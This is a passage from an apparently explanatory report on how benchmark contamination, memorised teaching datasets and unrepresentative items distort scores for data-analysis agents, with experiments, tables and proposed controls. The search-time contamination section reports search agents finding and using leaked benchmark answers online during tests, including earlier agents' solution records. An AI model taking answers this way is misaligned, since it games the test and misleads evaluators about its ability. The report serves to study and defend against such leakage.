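Bordt and colleagues also disguised familiar data in the 2024 paper that introduced the four memorization tests. They again used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model read 20 labelled rows written out as text ("Age = 30, WorkClass = Private") and then predicted the label of another row. It had no data file and could not run code.

Each dataset came in four formats. The original format kept the values from the public file, and the prompt named the dataset. In the perturbed format, the researchers changed individual digits that do not matter for the prediction and altered names and ID numbers, but still named the dataset in the prompt. In the renamed format, they also reworded the column names ("BMI" became "Body mass index"), recoded the categories, rounded the numbers and stopped naming the dataset. In the standardised format, they put every numeric column on the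 same scale and called the columns X1, X2 and so on.

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 showed no sign of having memorized the last four datasets. The intensive care data record whether a patient is in intensive or intermediate care.

| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Renamed | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96% | 82% | 80% | 65% |
| Adult | 81% | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| Pima diabetes | 74% | 73% | 73% | 62% |
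| Wine | 96% | 95% | 87% | 90% |
| Iris | 99% | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| ACS Income | 78% | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| ACS Travel | 62% | 62% | 65% | 48% |
| FICO | 67% | 67% | 68% | 59% |
| Intensive care | 69% | 71% | 71% | 55% |

Comparing results on the original and perturbed data isolates the effect of memorization, because the prediction problem stays the same but the rows no longer match any the model could have stored. GPT-4 scored 14 points lower on Titanic after this small change. Logistic regression scores 79% on Titanic, and GPT-4 beat it by 17 points on the original data but by only one point on the renamed data.

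The comparison between renamed and standardised data isolates the effect of general knowledge. A model can use what it knows about shipwrecks when the variables are called "sex" and "ticket class", but not when they are called X1 and X2. GPT-4 lost 15 points on Titanic at this step and 9 to 20 points on the four new datasets, whose rows it could not have memorised. The step from perturbed to renamed data is harder to interpret because it both removes the dataset's name and rounds the numbers. Either change could explain the 8-point drop on Wine.

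GPT-4 scored an average of 6 points lower on renamed data than on the original data across the five memorized datasets, and about one point higher across the four new ones in the table. Titanic accounts for half of the total loss, and the average loss without it is 4 points. The average loss from the perturbed format alone is 4 points with Titanic and 1.5 without it. Memorization inflated the Titanic score a great deal and the others modestly or not at all.

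GPT-4 had memorized most of the records in the Pima dataset, yet it predicted diabetes less accurately than logistic regression (74% against 78%). A model can evidently recall a record when asked to complete it and still not use that memory when asked for the label. Adult can be compared with ACS Income, which was built from newer census data to resemble it. Disguising the data lowered GPT-4's score by 2 points on Adult and 1 point on ACS Income. GPT-4 had memorized only Adult's opening rows, so the disguise hid little that it had memorized.

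The experiment has two weaknesses. Altering the Titanic names may have removed some legitimate predictive information, since a title such as "Master" identifies a boy, although sex and age remain in other columns. The GPT-4 version that produced these accuracies was also trained on data up to December 2023, when some of the "new" datasets were already public, so those datasets were not strictly unseen.

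A smaller experiment by the same team compared data from before and after the training cutoff instead of disguising the data. GPT-4 predicted the next day's value of the NASDAQ share index from the previous 20 days. Its typical error was 0.07% for 2020 and 1.30% for 2022, which was after the models' training cutoff. Repeating the previous day's value gave an error of 1.20% in 2022. Nobody can forecast a share index to within 0.07%, so the 2020 predictions must have come from memory.

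### Putting test questions into training on purpose

Researchers do not know how often a dataset appeared in a commercial model's training text. They can control this by training their own models. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch. They added questions from seven benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning to the training text, some 4 times and others up to 144 times, and left out 10,000 similar questions.

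The largest model correctly answered 52% of the withheld questions, 68% of those it had seen 4 times, 82% of those it had seen 12 times and 95% of those it had seen 144 times.

These models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio known as the Chinchilla rule. Most recent models are trained on far more, which weakens the effect. For a small model trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, 12 repetitions of the questions raised the score by 18 points. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the researchers could no longer measure any advantage. In another run, they inserted the questions during one early stretch of training, and five further Chinchilla amounts of clean text erased the benefit of even 144 repetitions. The later text had to be new, because when the researchers recycled the same 100 million tokens, the forgetting stopped before the advantage had disappeared.

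A repeat of the experiment used a larger model, OLMo-7B, whose developers publish its training text and intermediate versions. Inserting each question four times into the training text of a partly trained version raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

These results may mean that developers can stop worrying about contamination from a benchmark question that appeared on only a few web pages. Teaching datasets are a worse case because the models best remembered questions spread evenly through training, and copies of Iris in thousands of notebooks and course pages would tend to be spread that way. The researchers also warn against extending their results to random strings or other unique information, and a census weight or a coefficient with four decimal places is closer to that than to a general-knowledge question.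 GPT-4 can recite Iris, which shows that forgetting was not complete for the most copied files.

Those benchmarks only required the model to pick the most likely of a few completions. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied problems that require the model to write out a solution. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions in MATH, the set of competition problems. The models solved almost nothing with up to 10 copies, but their scores jumped to nearly the maximum at around 100 copies.

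The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Even after 316 copies, the models solved at most 0.02% of the altered problems. But these tiny models solved only 0.04% of the reworded problems without contamination, so they could score only by recitation. A capable model might recognise a reworded exercise and adapt the solution it remembers. Tests on models this small cannot show how often that happens, so the result offers only limited reassurance to developers who write new questions about old material, as *DSAEval*'s did.

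Exposure to even a single copy of the test set made the correct solutions far more predictable to the model but did not change its score. Exposure can therefore be detectable in a model's probabilities long before it raises the score.

Long solutions were also harder to recite than short ones. The researchers raised the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, from 0 to 1. After training on 316 copies, the largest model's accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens when the temperature was raised. If the same holds for agents, a memorized notebook of several hundred lines will often go wrong partway through, but a memorized coefficient such as 0.2212 will be easy to reproduce because it is only a few tokens long.

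### What carries over from predictors to agents

The models in these experiments had to answer from memory and the text they were given. An agent with a data file can instead fit a logistic regression, which gets about 79% on Titanic, and renaming the "Age" column to X3 would make little difference to the result. The 14-point loss therefore doesn't estimate how much an agent would lose on disguised data.

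The evidence of exposure applies to agents because they run on the same kind of language model. If a model has memorized the Titanic labels, any agent built on it has too. Like other leaked rows, these labels would help mainly on prediction items. Agents also have the model's general knowledge, so column names can help them decide which variables to include in a statistical model, just as they helped GPT-4 guess who survived.

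The perturbed format would reveal very little on an item that asks for a coefficient. Changing a few digits in the labour force data leaves the education coefficient close to 0.22, so an agent would pass whether it recalled the published number or fitted the model. An altered dataset can distinguish recall from fitting only if the correct answer changes by more than the scoring tolerance.

### Textbook questions against new ones

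*CauSciBench*, by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, reports scores by source for more than 300 questions about cause and effect. Some questions come from published research, others use textbook examples and classic datasets from QRData, and the rest use data the researchers simulated. The model has to choose the variables and the method, then write code to estimate the effect. The researchers edited the QRData questions to remove wording that gave away the method.

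The table shows GPT-5-mini's F1 scores (out of 100) for choosing the method under four prompting styles. ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and actions such as running code, is closest to how agents work.

| Prompting style | Research papers | Textbook and classic data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60.6 | 85.4 | 89.0 |
| Reasoning in words first | 53.8 | 88.4 | 91.6 |
| Reasoning through a program | 49.6 | 71.8 | 80.9 |
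| ReAct | 51.8 | 82.5 | 65.8 |
| Average | 54.0 | 82.0 | 81.8 |

If GPT-5-mini had done well on the textbook questions mainly by recalling them, it should have done worse on the simulated ones, which it could not have seen. The averages are almost identical. This is evidence against a large effect of leakage on the choice of method only if the two groups of questions are equally hard, and they may not be. The researchers made each simulated question by choosing a method, generating data to suit it and having a GPT model write a story around the data. Such a story may make the right method more obvious than a textbook exercise does.

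The averages also combine opposite results. The simulated questions were easier by 3 to 9 points under three of the prompting styles, but the textbook questions were easier by 17 points under ReAct. Recall or technical failures could produce such a gap. OpenAI's o3, another model in the study, completed its code less than half the time under ReAct.

The 28-point gap between textbook questions and research papers does not measure leakage either. Acharya and colleagues attribute it to the research data, which have more variables, need more preparation and come from more complicated study designs. The research group is also exposed to leakage. Its printed example uses David Card's 1993 study of education and earnings, a staple of econometrics teaching, and the stored answer (0.132) comes from a table in Card's paper. GPT-5-mini's low scores on this group suggest that a published answer often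 did not lead it to the right method.

### Before and after the knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data end. If contamination inflates scores, a model should do better on tasks published before that date than on equally difficult ones published later. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for agents that do machine-learning research. Each task gives the agent a question from a published paper about the behaviour of language models. The agent designs an experiment, runs it and writes a conclusion, which a language model compares with the paper's findings claim by claim.

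The researchers first graded the 30 main tasks as easy, medium or hard, because a difference in difficulty between tasks from before and after the cutoff could look like contamination. For the agent running on GPT-5, 6 of the 18 earlier tasks were easy, compared with 1 of the 12 later ones. It averaged about 44 on the earlier tasks and 30 on the later ones, but part of that difference comes from the larger share of easy tasks before the cutoff. The table gives the averages within each grade, with the number of tasks in brackets.

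| Model | Difficulty | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

On hard tasks, both agents did better on the papers published after the cutoff, which is the opposite of what contamination would produce. The other comparisons gave mixed results. The researchers conclude that there is no strong sign of contamination, but say they have not proved its absence.

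The samples are too small to support more than that. GPT-5's medium tasks show the largest gap, 21 points in the direction that contamination predicts. The scores had a standard deviation of 15.1 points across the seven earlier tasks and 23.8 across the six later ones, so the standard error of the gap is

√(15.1²/7 + 23.8²/6) ≈ 11 points.

A gap must be about twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation, so even a 20-point effect could go undetected here. The groups of one or two tasks are too small to be informative on their own. The dates are also approximate, and a paper published before the cutoff may not have been in the training data.

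The result would not transfer easily to teaching datasets, even with larger samples. A conference paper from 2024 had only months to spread before these cutoffs, while solutions to textbook exercises have had decades. Iris and the labour force data also have no "after" group, because people began posting solutions long before any current model's training ended. A developer can only compare old exercises with new ones of similar difficulty.

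Bean and colleagues point out that when many developers try to raise their scores on a widely used benchmark, their methods come to fit it. An agent could therefore do better on familiar items because its developer tuned it on them, even if those items were not in its training data.

### Answers found during the test

Even if an agent with web access has not memorized a benchmark, it may find the questions or answers online while taking the test. This is called search-time contamination. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, using three sets of difficult questions, including Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be hard for AI. For about 3% of the questions, search agents found a copy of the dataset, with answers, on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that they had found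 it, according to the summary on Scale Labs' website.

The researchers then blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions. This is a good design because only the access changes. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15% for agents from the search company Perplexity, according to the news article *Search-capable AI agents may cheat on benchmark tests*. Only 3% of the questions were affected, so the score on a whole benchmark would fall by less than half a point.

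Old examination questions leak much more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. Several of these benchmarks come from licensing or entrance exams, and exam-preparation sites and forums repost such questions, much as course pages and help forums repost textbook exercises. The researchers recorded every page opened by Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent from Alibaba, and had a language model judge whether the page revealed the answer.

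On 507 of 2,089 questions from MedMCQA, a dataset built from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent opened a page that revealed the answer. Its provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it opened such a page and 79% of the time one step later. Its final answers were correct on about 95% of the leaked questions and about 85% of the others. Leaving out the leaked questions would therefore lower its score by only 2 or 3 points, from 87% to about 85%.

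The researchers put the largest score inflation at 4 percentage points, on a 149-question subset of Humanity's Last Exam, but their own counts suggest it was smaller. The agent found the answers to only 3 of the questions, and excluding those 3 lowers its score from 24.8% to 23.3%. The 4-point figure matches the difference between the full score and the score on questions whose search results contained no suspicious link, but those questions may have been harder.

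Commercial agents can find many benchmark answers online without scoring much higher. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 questions in MedQA, a benchmark from the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. A model that already knows the material gains almost nothing from finding the answers, so the share of questions whose answers it finds is a poor guide to how much its score is inflated.

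Leakage also depends on where an agent searches. Valyu, which seems to favour curated sources such as the research database PubMed, visited no answer pages for MedQA, but it visited them for 78% of the questions on a benchmark drawn from PubMed articles.

Evaluators have begun to block agents from finding benchmark answers online. *Web$hell* (2026) removes benchmark pages that contain answers, including those on Hugging Face, from search results and prevents agents from opening them. *Glasseek* (2026) finds that the accuracy of several leading open search agents drops noticeably when such leaks are blocked. Its examples of leakage include agents that found the solution records of earlier agents.

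Blocking web pages that contain the answers works well when those pages are few and known. It is much harder for a textbook dataset, whose solutions may be in package documentation, lecture notes and forum posts that an agent could legitimately consult for help with the method. Blocking them all would nearly disconnect the agent from the web, which is acceptable for most data-analysis items because the agent needs only the data file and the software.

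### Controls for an agent that has the file

An agent without web access can still answer from memory. The no-data control tests for this by giving the agent the benchmark question without the data file. If an agent passes 80% of items with the files and 30% without them, it passes at least 50% of the items only when it has the file. Its passes without the files may reflect recall, general knowledge or lucky guesses.

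The prompt for the no-data control should ask for the agent's best guess. Otherwise a well-behaved agent will reply that it can't fit a regression without data, which would make the no-data score misleadingly low. The prompt should also include the column names, because an agent that opens the real file sees names like kids5 and kids618 and may recognise the dataset from them. The control should allow the same recognition.

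The altered-data control modifies the original file so that the correct answer changes. In the labour force item, some changes have an exactly predictable effect on the logit coefficient. Giving education in months instead of years, in both the file and its description, divides the education coefficient by twelve. Recoding the outcome from working to not working reverses the coefficient's sign.

| Version of the item | Correct education coefficient | What the reply 0.2212 would suggest |
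|---|---|---|
| Original file | 0.2212 | The agent fitted the model or recalled the result |
| No file | None can be computed | The agent recalled the result |
| Education in months | 0.0184 | The agent recalled the result |
| Outcome reversed | −0.2212 | The agent recalled the result or misread the codes |
| Columns and dataset disguised | 0.2212 | The agent probably fitted the model |

The first two alterations detect answer leakage. The disguised version is better at detecting method leakage, as long as the question does not list the variables to include. If an agent chooses the textbook's seven terms from the original file but a different set from the disguised one, it was relying on something the disguise removed, which could be memory of this dataset or ordinary knowledge that young children affect a mother's working hours. To tell these apart, an evaluator could reword the column names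 while keeping their meaning clear, and remove the dataset's description, as in the renamed format of the prediction experiment.

Studies that run such controls on data-analysis items are hard to find. The comparison of QRData questions with and without their files was in effect a no-data control, and GPT-4 did better without the files. Srivastava and colleagues warn of a related problem in causal discovery research, where methods that use a language model and ignore the data can appear to beat statistical methods that analyse it, because the model may know the standard examples. A benchmark that reports only the final score cannot show whether this has happened.

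*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) includes a control on agents that did have files. Each task has a short story and a table of data, both newly generated from a causal model that the agent cannot see. The agent works in an isolated environment without a network connection. Some variable names come from a collection of real cause-and-effect pairs, so an agent might ignore the table and answer from what it already knows about, for example, irrigation and soil erosion. To test for this, the researchers changed only the story and the variable names in matched versions of the tasks, and the results were stable.

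This control tests whether agents depend on familiar subject matter. It cannot measure recall of a published dataset or answer, because the data were new in every version. The scores do show how well current agents handle tables they could not have seen in training or looked up. On the main exam, GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the tasks with a single right-or-wrong answer, including some where the correct reply was that the data were not enough to answer the question. GPT-5.5 passed 81%. The exam has only about 34 such tasks, so GPT-6 Astra's score means one or two mistakes per run.

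## Whether teaching material represents real analytical work

An agent can do well on data it has never seen and still be poor at a particular job, because the job may consist mostly of other kinds of work. Whether a benchmark is representative therefore depends on its target population, the full set of tasks that the score is meant to stand for, such as all the analyses a hospital's research office runs in a year.

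Developers also need a list of those tasks to draw items from (a sampling frame) and a weight for each kind of task, usually its share of the work. Textbook authors need neither, because they choose examples to make a lesson clear. An exercise on the labour force data may be a poor sample of a labour ministry's workload even if it represents econometrics homework very well.

Few benchmark developers draw items from such a list at random. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% of the benchmarks used at least some random sampling from a defined set of tasks. Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, meaning they used datasets that were easy to get, and a further 27.0% did so in part. Reusing textbook exercises is usually convenience sampling too. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

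### How the weights change a score

Suppose that a share w_k of the work is of kind k, and that an agent scores s_k on that kind. Its overall score is

Σ w_k s_k,

where the weights add up to 1. Take an agent that scores 90% on clean tables and 50% on everything else. On a benchmark with 79% clean tables, its score is

0.79 × 90 + 0.21 × 50 ≈ 82%.

For a user whose work is only 40% clean tables, the same agent would score

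0.40 × 90 + 0.60 × 50 = 66%.

The weights can also change which agent scores higher. A second agent that scores 75% on clean tables and 70% on the rest would score 74% on the benchmark, well behind the first. On the user's work it would score 72% and beat the first. The first agent leads only if clean tables make up more than 57% of the work.

The 79/21 split is close to the one in *DSAEval*, where 79.1% of the data instances are tabular, although tables can be messy too. *DSAEval* argues that this reflects common practice, but warns against treating the total score as equally valid for every kind of data. The best models scored about 8.3 out of 10 on data analysis, while all 13 models averaged 6.31 on images and 6.25 on text.

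Reweighting can't correct for work that the benchmark omits. If an agent scores 82% on the kinds of task a benchmark covers, and those make up 70% of a user's work, its overall score for that user could be anything from 57% to 87%.

### Textbook and research questions about causes

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* has 120 questions from political science papers and 54 from three textbooks on causal inference. The two groups rely on very different research designs. Most of the textbook questions use conditional exogeneity, the assumption that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets a treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. In symbols,

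(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ D | X,

where Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's outcomes with and without the treatment, D records whether they got it, and X is the set of recorded characteristics. For the labour force data, an analyst who gives the education coefficient a causal meaning has to assume that nothing unrecorded, such as ambition, affects both schooling and work.

The research papers use other designs. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who barely won or lost an election. An instrumental variable affects who gets the treatment and affects the outcome only through the treatment.

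The developers tested whether GPT-5.3 named the right design and whether its whole plan was correct, including the choice of control variables. They also measured how far its estimate was from the reference.

| Design | Research questions | Textbook questions | Design correct | Whole plan correct | Median error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 62 | 5 | 94.0% | 59.7% | 9.7% |
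| Regression discontinuity | 39 | 5 | 95.5% | 11.4% | 21.0% |
| Instrumental variable | 19 | 3 | 86.4% | 36.4% | 50.1% |
| Conditional exogeneity | 0 | 40 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% |
| Randomized trial | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |

The developers took their research questions from three projects that had reanalysed published studies, one for each design other than conditional exogeneity. The zero for conditional exogeneity therefore doesn't mean that political scientists avoid it, and the research questions aren't a representative sample of research either.

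The developers don't report scores by source, but their counts limit what those scores could be. GPT-5.3 named the wrong design for 24 of the conditional exogeneity questions and nine of the others. Depending on which source those nine came from, it named the right design for 39–56% of the textbook questions and 93–100% of the research questions.

This gap is weak evidence that textbook questions are harder. All 24 conditional exogeneity errors involve IHDP, the data on home visits to infants that QRData also uses. GPT-5.3 called the study a randomized trial each time, and the developers suspect that the word "assignment" in the question misled it. Memorization could also have contributed, because the original programme was a randomized trial, and a researcher later removed some of the treated children to make the comparison non-random.

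The estimates, however, had a median error of only 4.0% for conditional exogeneity, so a benchmark that scored just the final number would have made these textbook questions look easy.

Even exact scores by source would mix the effect of the design with the effect of familiarity, because the textbook questions use different designs from the research questions but also come from widely read books and have clearer documentation. Separating these effects requires textbook and research questions that share a design, and only 13 of the textbook questions have research counterparts. With five questions on a design, one extra mistake lowers the score by 20 percentage points. CauSciBench's gap between textbook questions and research papers is hard to interpret for the same reason.

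### Coverage of skills and occupations

*AgenticDataBench* samples from an explicit list of skills. The list comes from 6,510 well-rated solutions to data-science problems on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. A language model split the solutions into 29,602 steps, and software and expert reviewers grouped similar steps into 433 skills, such as "Handling Missing Data". Together, the benchmark's 344 tasks use all 433.

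The developers aimed to cover every skill rather than to match how often each one occurs. Experts at Ant Group put together 600 tasks from the company's work, and an algorithm repeatedly picked the task that added the most new skills. After expert review, 102 remained. For the 242 tasks on public data, the developers sampled common skills more often at first, but divided each skill's weight by one plus the number of times they had already used it. If one skill occurs ten times as often as another, the two have equal weight once the developers have sampled the common skill nine times and the rare one not at all.

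This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, because a proportional sample would contain many near-identical tasks. However, the average score then doesn't estimate how often an agent would succeed on typical work. Stack Overflow is also an imperfect record of what analysts do. People post there when they are stuck on code, so it contains little of their routine work or their discussions with clients about what to measure.

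The paper reports scores for each of 15 domains, so readers can weight the domains to match their own work. The best agent overall, OpenAI's Codex software running the Kimi-K2.5 model, scored 48.8%, with domain scores ranging from 23.3% on real estate to 74.0% on loan risk. A user whose work is split equally between real estate and healthcare should expect about 27%, while an equal split between loan risk and energy should give about 71%. The Smolagents software with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored two points lower than this agent overall but did better on marketing tasks, with 47.5% compared to 32.2%.

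In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a much broader target population, the whole US labour market. They had GPT-5 match a sample of the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks to fields of work and skills in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. On 90 tasks that people also checked, agreement was about 90%.

Most of the benchmark tasks fell under computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark tasks and law for 0.3%, although a language model classified 88% of managers' tasks and 70% of legal workers' tasks as digital. The benchmark percentages depend on how the researchers sampled. They took about 300 tasks from most of the large benchmarks, so a benchmark with 16,833 tasks counted no more than one with 418.

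Few of the 43 benchmarks are about data analysis, and the list does not include QRData or *DSAEval*, so the study doesn't measure how representative textbook items are. Weighting by employment also doesn't suit every purpose. A company that wants an agent for its statisticians has little use for weights based on how many Americans work in law. To represent all the data analysis that people do at work, the weights would have to count analyses by accountants, managers and nurses as well as by data scientists.

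Wang and colleagues also distinguish relevance from representativeness, since a task can belong to a field but leave out the context and complexity of the real work. In their sample, 27.0% of tasks required only one skill. Textbook exercises have clear instructions and easily checked answers, and Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to developers' preference for such tasks because they are convenient.

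### What the Adult dataset gets wrong about income

A benchmark could contain the right share of income-prediction tasks and still mislead if all of them used the Adult dataset. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the dataset to a 1994 US census survey and rebuilt a slightly larger version that includes each person's actual income, whereas the original records only whether someone earned more than $50,000.

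That cutoff was high for 1994, when the median income was $26,000. It was at the 76th percentile of income for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A logistic regression trained on Adult is right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. Someone who saw only these accuracy figures might conclude that income models work better for women and Black people.

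Most of that advantage comes from the cutoff. Always guessing "below $50,000" would be right for about 76% of people overall, 88% of Black people and 89% of women. The regression improves on that guess by about 9 percentage points overall, but by only 3 or 4 for each of the two groups.

Ding and colleagues then moved the income cutoff between $6,000 and $70,000. Both accuracy and the differences between groups changed considerably. They also tested three methods for making a model predict high incomes equally often for different groups. These methods reduced accuracy much more near a cutoff of $25,000 than near $50,000. A researcher using the original dataset, with its $50,000 cutoff, would have concluded that this kind of fairness requires little loss of accuracy.

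The same $50,000 cutoff also means something different in later years. In the researchers' replacement dataset, built from 2018 census data on about 1.7 million people, always guessing "below $50,000" is right only 63.1% of the time. The replacement also separates the data by state, and when the researchers trained a model in one state and tested it in another, accuracy and fairness could improve or worsen.

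These problems don't make the original survey unreliable, and Ding and colleagues praise the US Census Bureau's data collection. An agent that reports 92.7% accuracy for women can be correct about the file, and a benchmark should give it credit. But the figure may not hold for income prediction in general, and the agent's success is not evidence that it would notice the problem with the cutoff.

### Coursework scores and research scores

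A test can cover a field badly (poor content validity) and still predict performance in it (good criterion validity). If agents that do better on coursework also do better on research, coursework is a useful test even if it doesn't resemble research.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Master Econometrics?*, tested the same systems on coursework and research. They built a specialist agent with ready-made tools for common econometric methods, and compared it with a general data-analysis agent and with GPT-4o writing Python or Stata code in a single attempt. All four used GPT-4o, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison between coursework and research is still useful.

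The coursework set had 18 exercises from a doctoral course at the University of Hong Kong, and the research set had 45 tasks from published papers. Chen and colleagues counted a result as a partial replication if the coefficient and its standard error were both within 5% of the reference, and as a perfect replication if both were within 1% and the p-value was within 0.01.

| System | Perfect, coursework | Perfect, papers | Partial, coursework | Partial, papers |
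|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist agent | 51.9% | 27.4% | 59.3% | 37.8% |
| General agent | 28.9% | 14.8% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o, Python code | 12.2% | 8.4% | 16.7% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o, Stata code | 10.0% | 17.8% | 11.1% | 22.2% |

The specialist agent came first on both coursework and papers, but the coursework results greatly overstated its advantage. It led the general agent by 26 points on partial replications of coursework and by only 2 points on papers. The Stata code came last on coursework but beat the Python code on papers, perhaps because the coursework solutions were in Python and most of the papers' original code was in Stata.

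The drop in the specialist agent's score could in principle come from a different mix of methods. The table gives the agent's partial replication rate for each method. A propensity score is a person's estimated chance of getting the treatment. Analysts use it to make treated and untreated people comparable.

| Method | Coursework tasks | Coursework score | Paper tasks | Paper score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
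| Ordinary and panel regression | 8 | 50.0% | 23 | 42.0% |
| Propensity score | 2 | 33.3% | 6 | 77.8% |
| Instrumental variable | 2 | 100% | 8 | 12.5% |
| Difference-in-differences | 2 | 33.3% | 3 | 33.3% |
| Regression discontinuity | 4 | 83.3% | 5 | 13.3% |

Applying the papers' mix of methods to the coursework scores gives

(23 × 50.0 + 6 × 33.3 + 8 × 100 + 3 × 33.3 + 5 × 83.3) / 45 ≈ 59%,

which is the same as the original coursework score. The mix of methods therefore explains none of the drop. The agent scored lower on papers than on coursework for regression, instrumental variables and regression discontinuity, which account for 36 of the 45 paper tasks. It scored the same for difference-in-differences and much higher for propensity scores. Where its scores fell, the papers may have required more complicated models. For example, 53% of the paper tasks used fixed effects, which allow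 each state, firm or year its own baseline, compared with 22% of the coursework tasks.

These samples are too small to settle much. Chen and colleagues ran each task several times, but repeated runs don't add new tasks. If runs on the same task usually agree, the 21-point drop in partial replications has a standard error of about 14 points. Four systems built on one model are also too few to show how closely coursework and research scores correlate.

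Both sets leave out much of what researchers do, because the prompts name the method, the treatment, the outcome and the control variables, and an agent only has to carry out the instructions.

### Larger sets of research tasks

InferenceNet, a later and much larger set of journal tasks, has more than 2,482 tasks from 36 journals in economics, business and related fields, mostly from 2022 to 2025. Its benchmark sample has 1,000 Stata tasks from 286 articles in 15 journals. Another data card for the same project, under the name InferNet, lists more than 2,644 tasks and a sample from 10 journals, so reported scores should specify the version.

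A sample this size solves the problem of small numbers, although the tasks are not 1,000 independent tests because each article supplies an average of 3.5. The instructions remain a problem because each task still specifies the variables and the method, and the agent returns a coefficient, a standard error and a p-value. The sample also has no matching set of coursework, so it can't show whether coursework scores predict research scores unless someone tests the same agents on both.

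In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the results of 48 social science papers, all of which people had already reproduced. Each agent received the original data and a description of the methods, which a language model had extracted from the paper. The agents had to write all the code and fill in the papers' results tables. The original analyses averaged 5,599 lines of code and 107 regression coefficients per paper, whereas the labour force item needs one command and one coefficient.

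The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in the OpenCode software, got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". More than 80% of its coefficients were within the original 95% confidence interval. But it produced only 86% of the coefficients it was supposed to, so it got the sign right for about 78% of the total. Agents did worse on whole papers, and even the highest-scoring ones earned an A (roughly, results within 2% of the original) on only about a fifth of them.

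Many failures came from problems that a textbook exercise would have removed. For example, one paper did not explain that the data coded Democrats as 200. One agent guessed 100 and got a C for the table, while another guessed 200 and got a B. An automated analysis attributed more discrepancies to gaps in the papers than to mistakes by the agents, although human checkers confirmed only 67% of the causes they reviewed.

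Even this set is probably easier than research in general, because Kohler and colleagues included only papers that people could reproduce from available data. The set also tests only one kind of research work. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* describes one benchmark on whether a finding holds up in new data and a planned one on whether it holds up under other reasonable analyses of the same data. A textbook with a single printed answer provides little material for either benchmark.

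### The case for teaching items

Teaching items can still be useful as tests of prerequisites, even if passing them doesn't show that an agent can do real analytical work. An agent that can't fit a regression to a tidy file is unlikely to manage a study with several files and unclear instructions.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of agents are good enough for research work. Suppose also that 95% of those agents pass a textbook test, and that 70% of the others pass it too. The chance that an agent is good enough is then

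0.30 × 0.95 / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.70) ≈ 37% after a pass,

0.30 × 0.05 / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.30) ≈ 7% after a failure.

A pass barely changes the initial estimate of 30%, but a failure nearly rules the agent out.

Simple items also make it easier to find the cause of a failure. One of Chen's coursework exercises is to estimate how smoking during pregnancy affects birth weight. The reference answer is a reduction of about 208 grams, and the general agent reported 104. It had split the data into a training set and a test set, as people do to check predictions, although the exercise only required an estimate from all the data. The same mistake would damage a research project too, but would be much harder to spot among thousands of lines of code.

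The same exercise shows why some failures mean very little. Chen and colleagues mention that an analyst could also include the mothers' other characteristics in the final regression. Including them gives a reduction of 213 grams, with a standard error about 8% smaller than the reference value. An agent that made this reasonable choice would fail even the partial standard.

Some other results contradict the idea that research builds on coursework. The general agent failed every run of the two propensity-score exercises in the coursework, yet it partially replicated the results in 72% of its runs on the six propensity-score tasks from papers. With only two exercises, a peculiarity in each could explain the failures. But a developer who had used those exercises to screen agents would have rejected one that could at least partly do the research tasks.

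Failures also become less informative as agents improve. If an agent passes 95% of a textbook set and a few percent of the items are faulty or ambiguous, those items could account for most of its failures.

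## Checks to make before trusting a score

If faulty items could account for most of a strong agent's failures, a developer has to check the benchmark before relying heavily on the score. In 2025 Zhu and colleagues published a list of such checks, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and applied it to ten benchmarks.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

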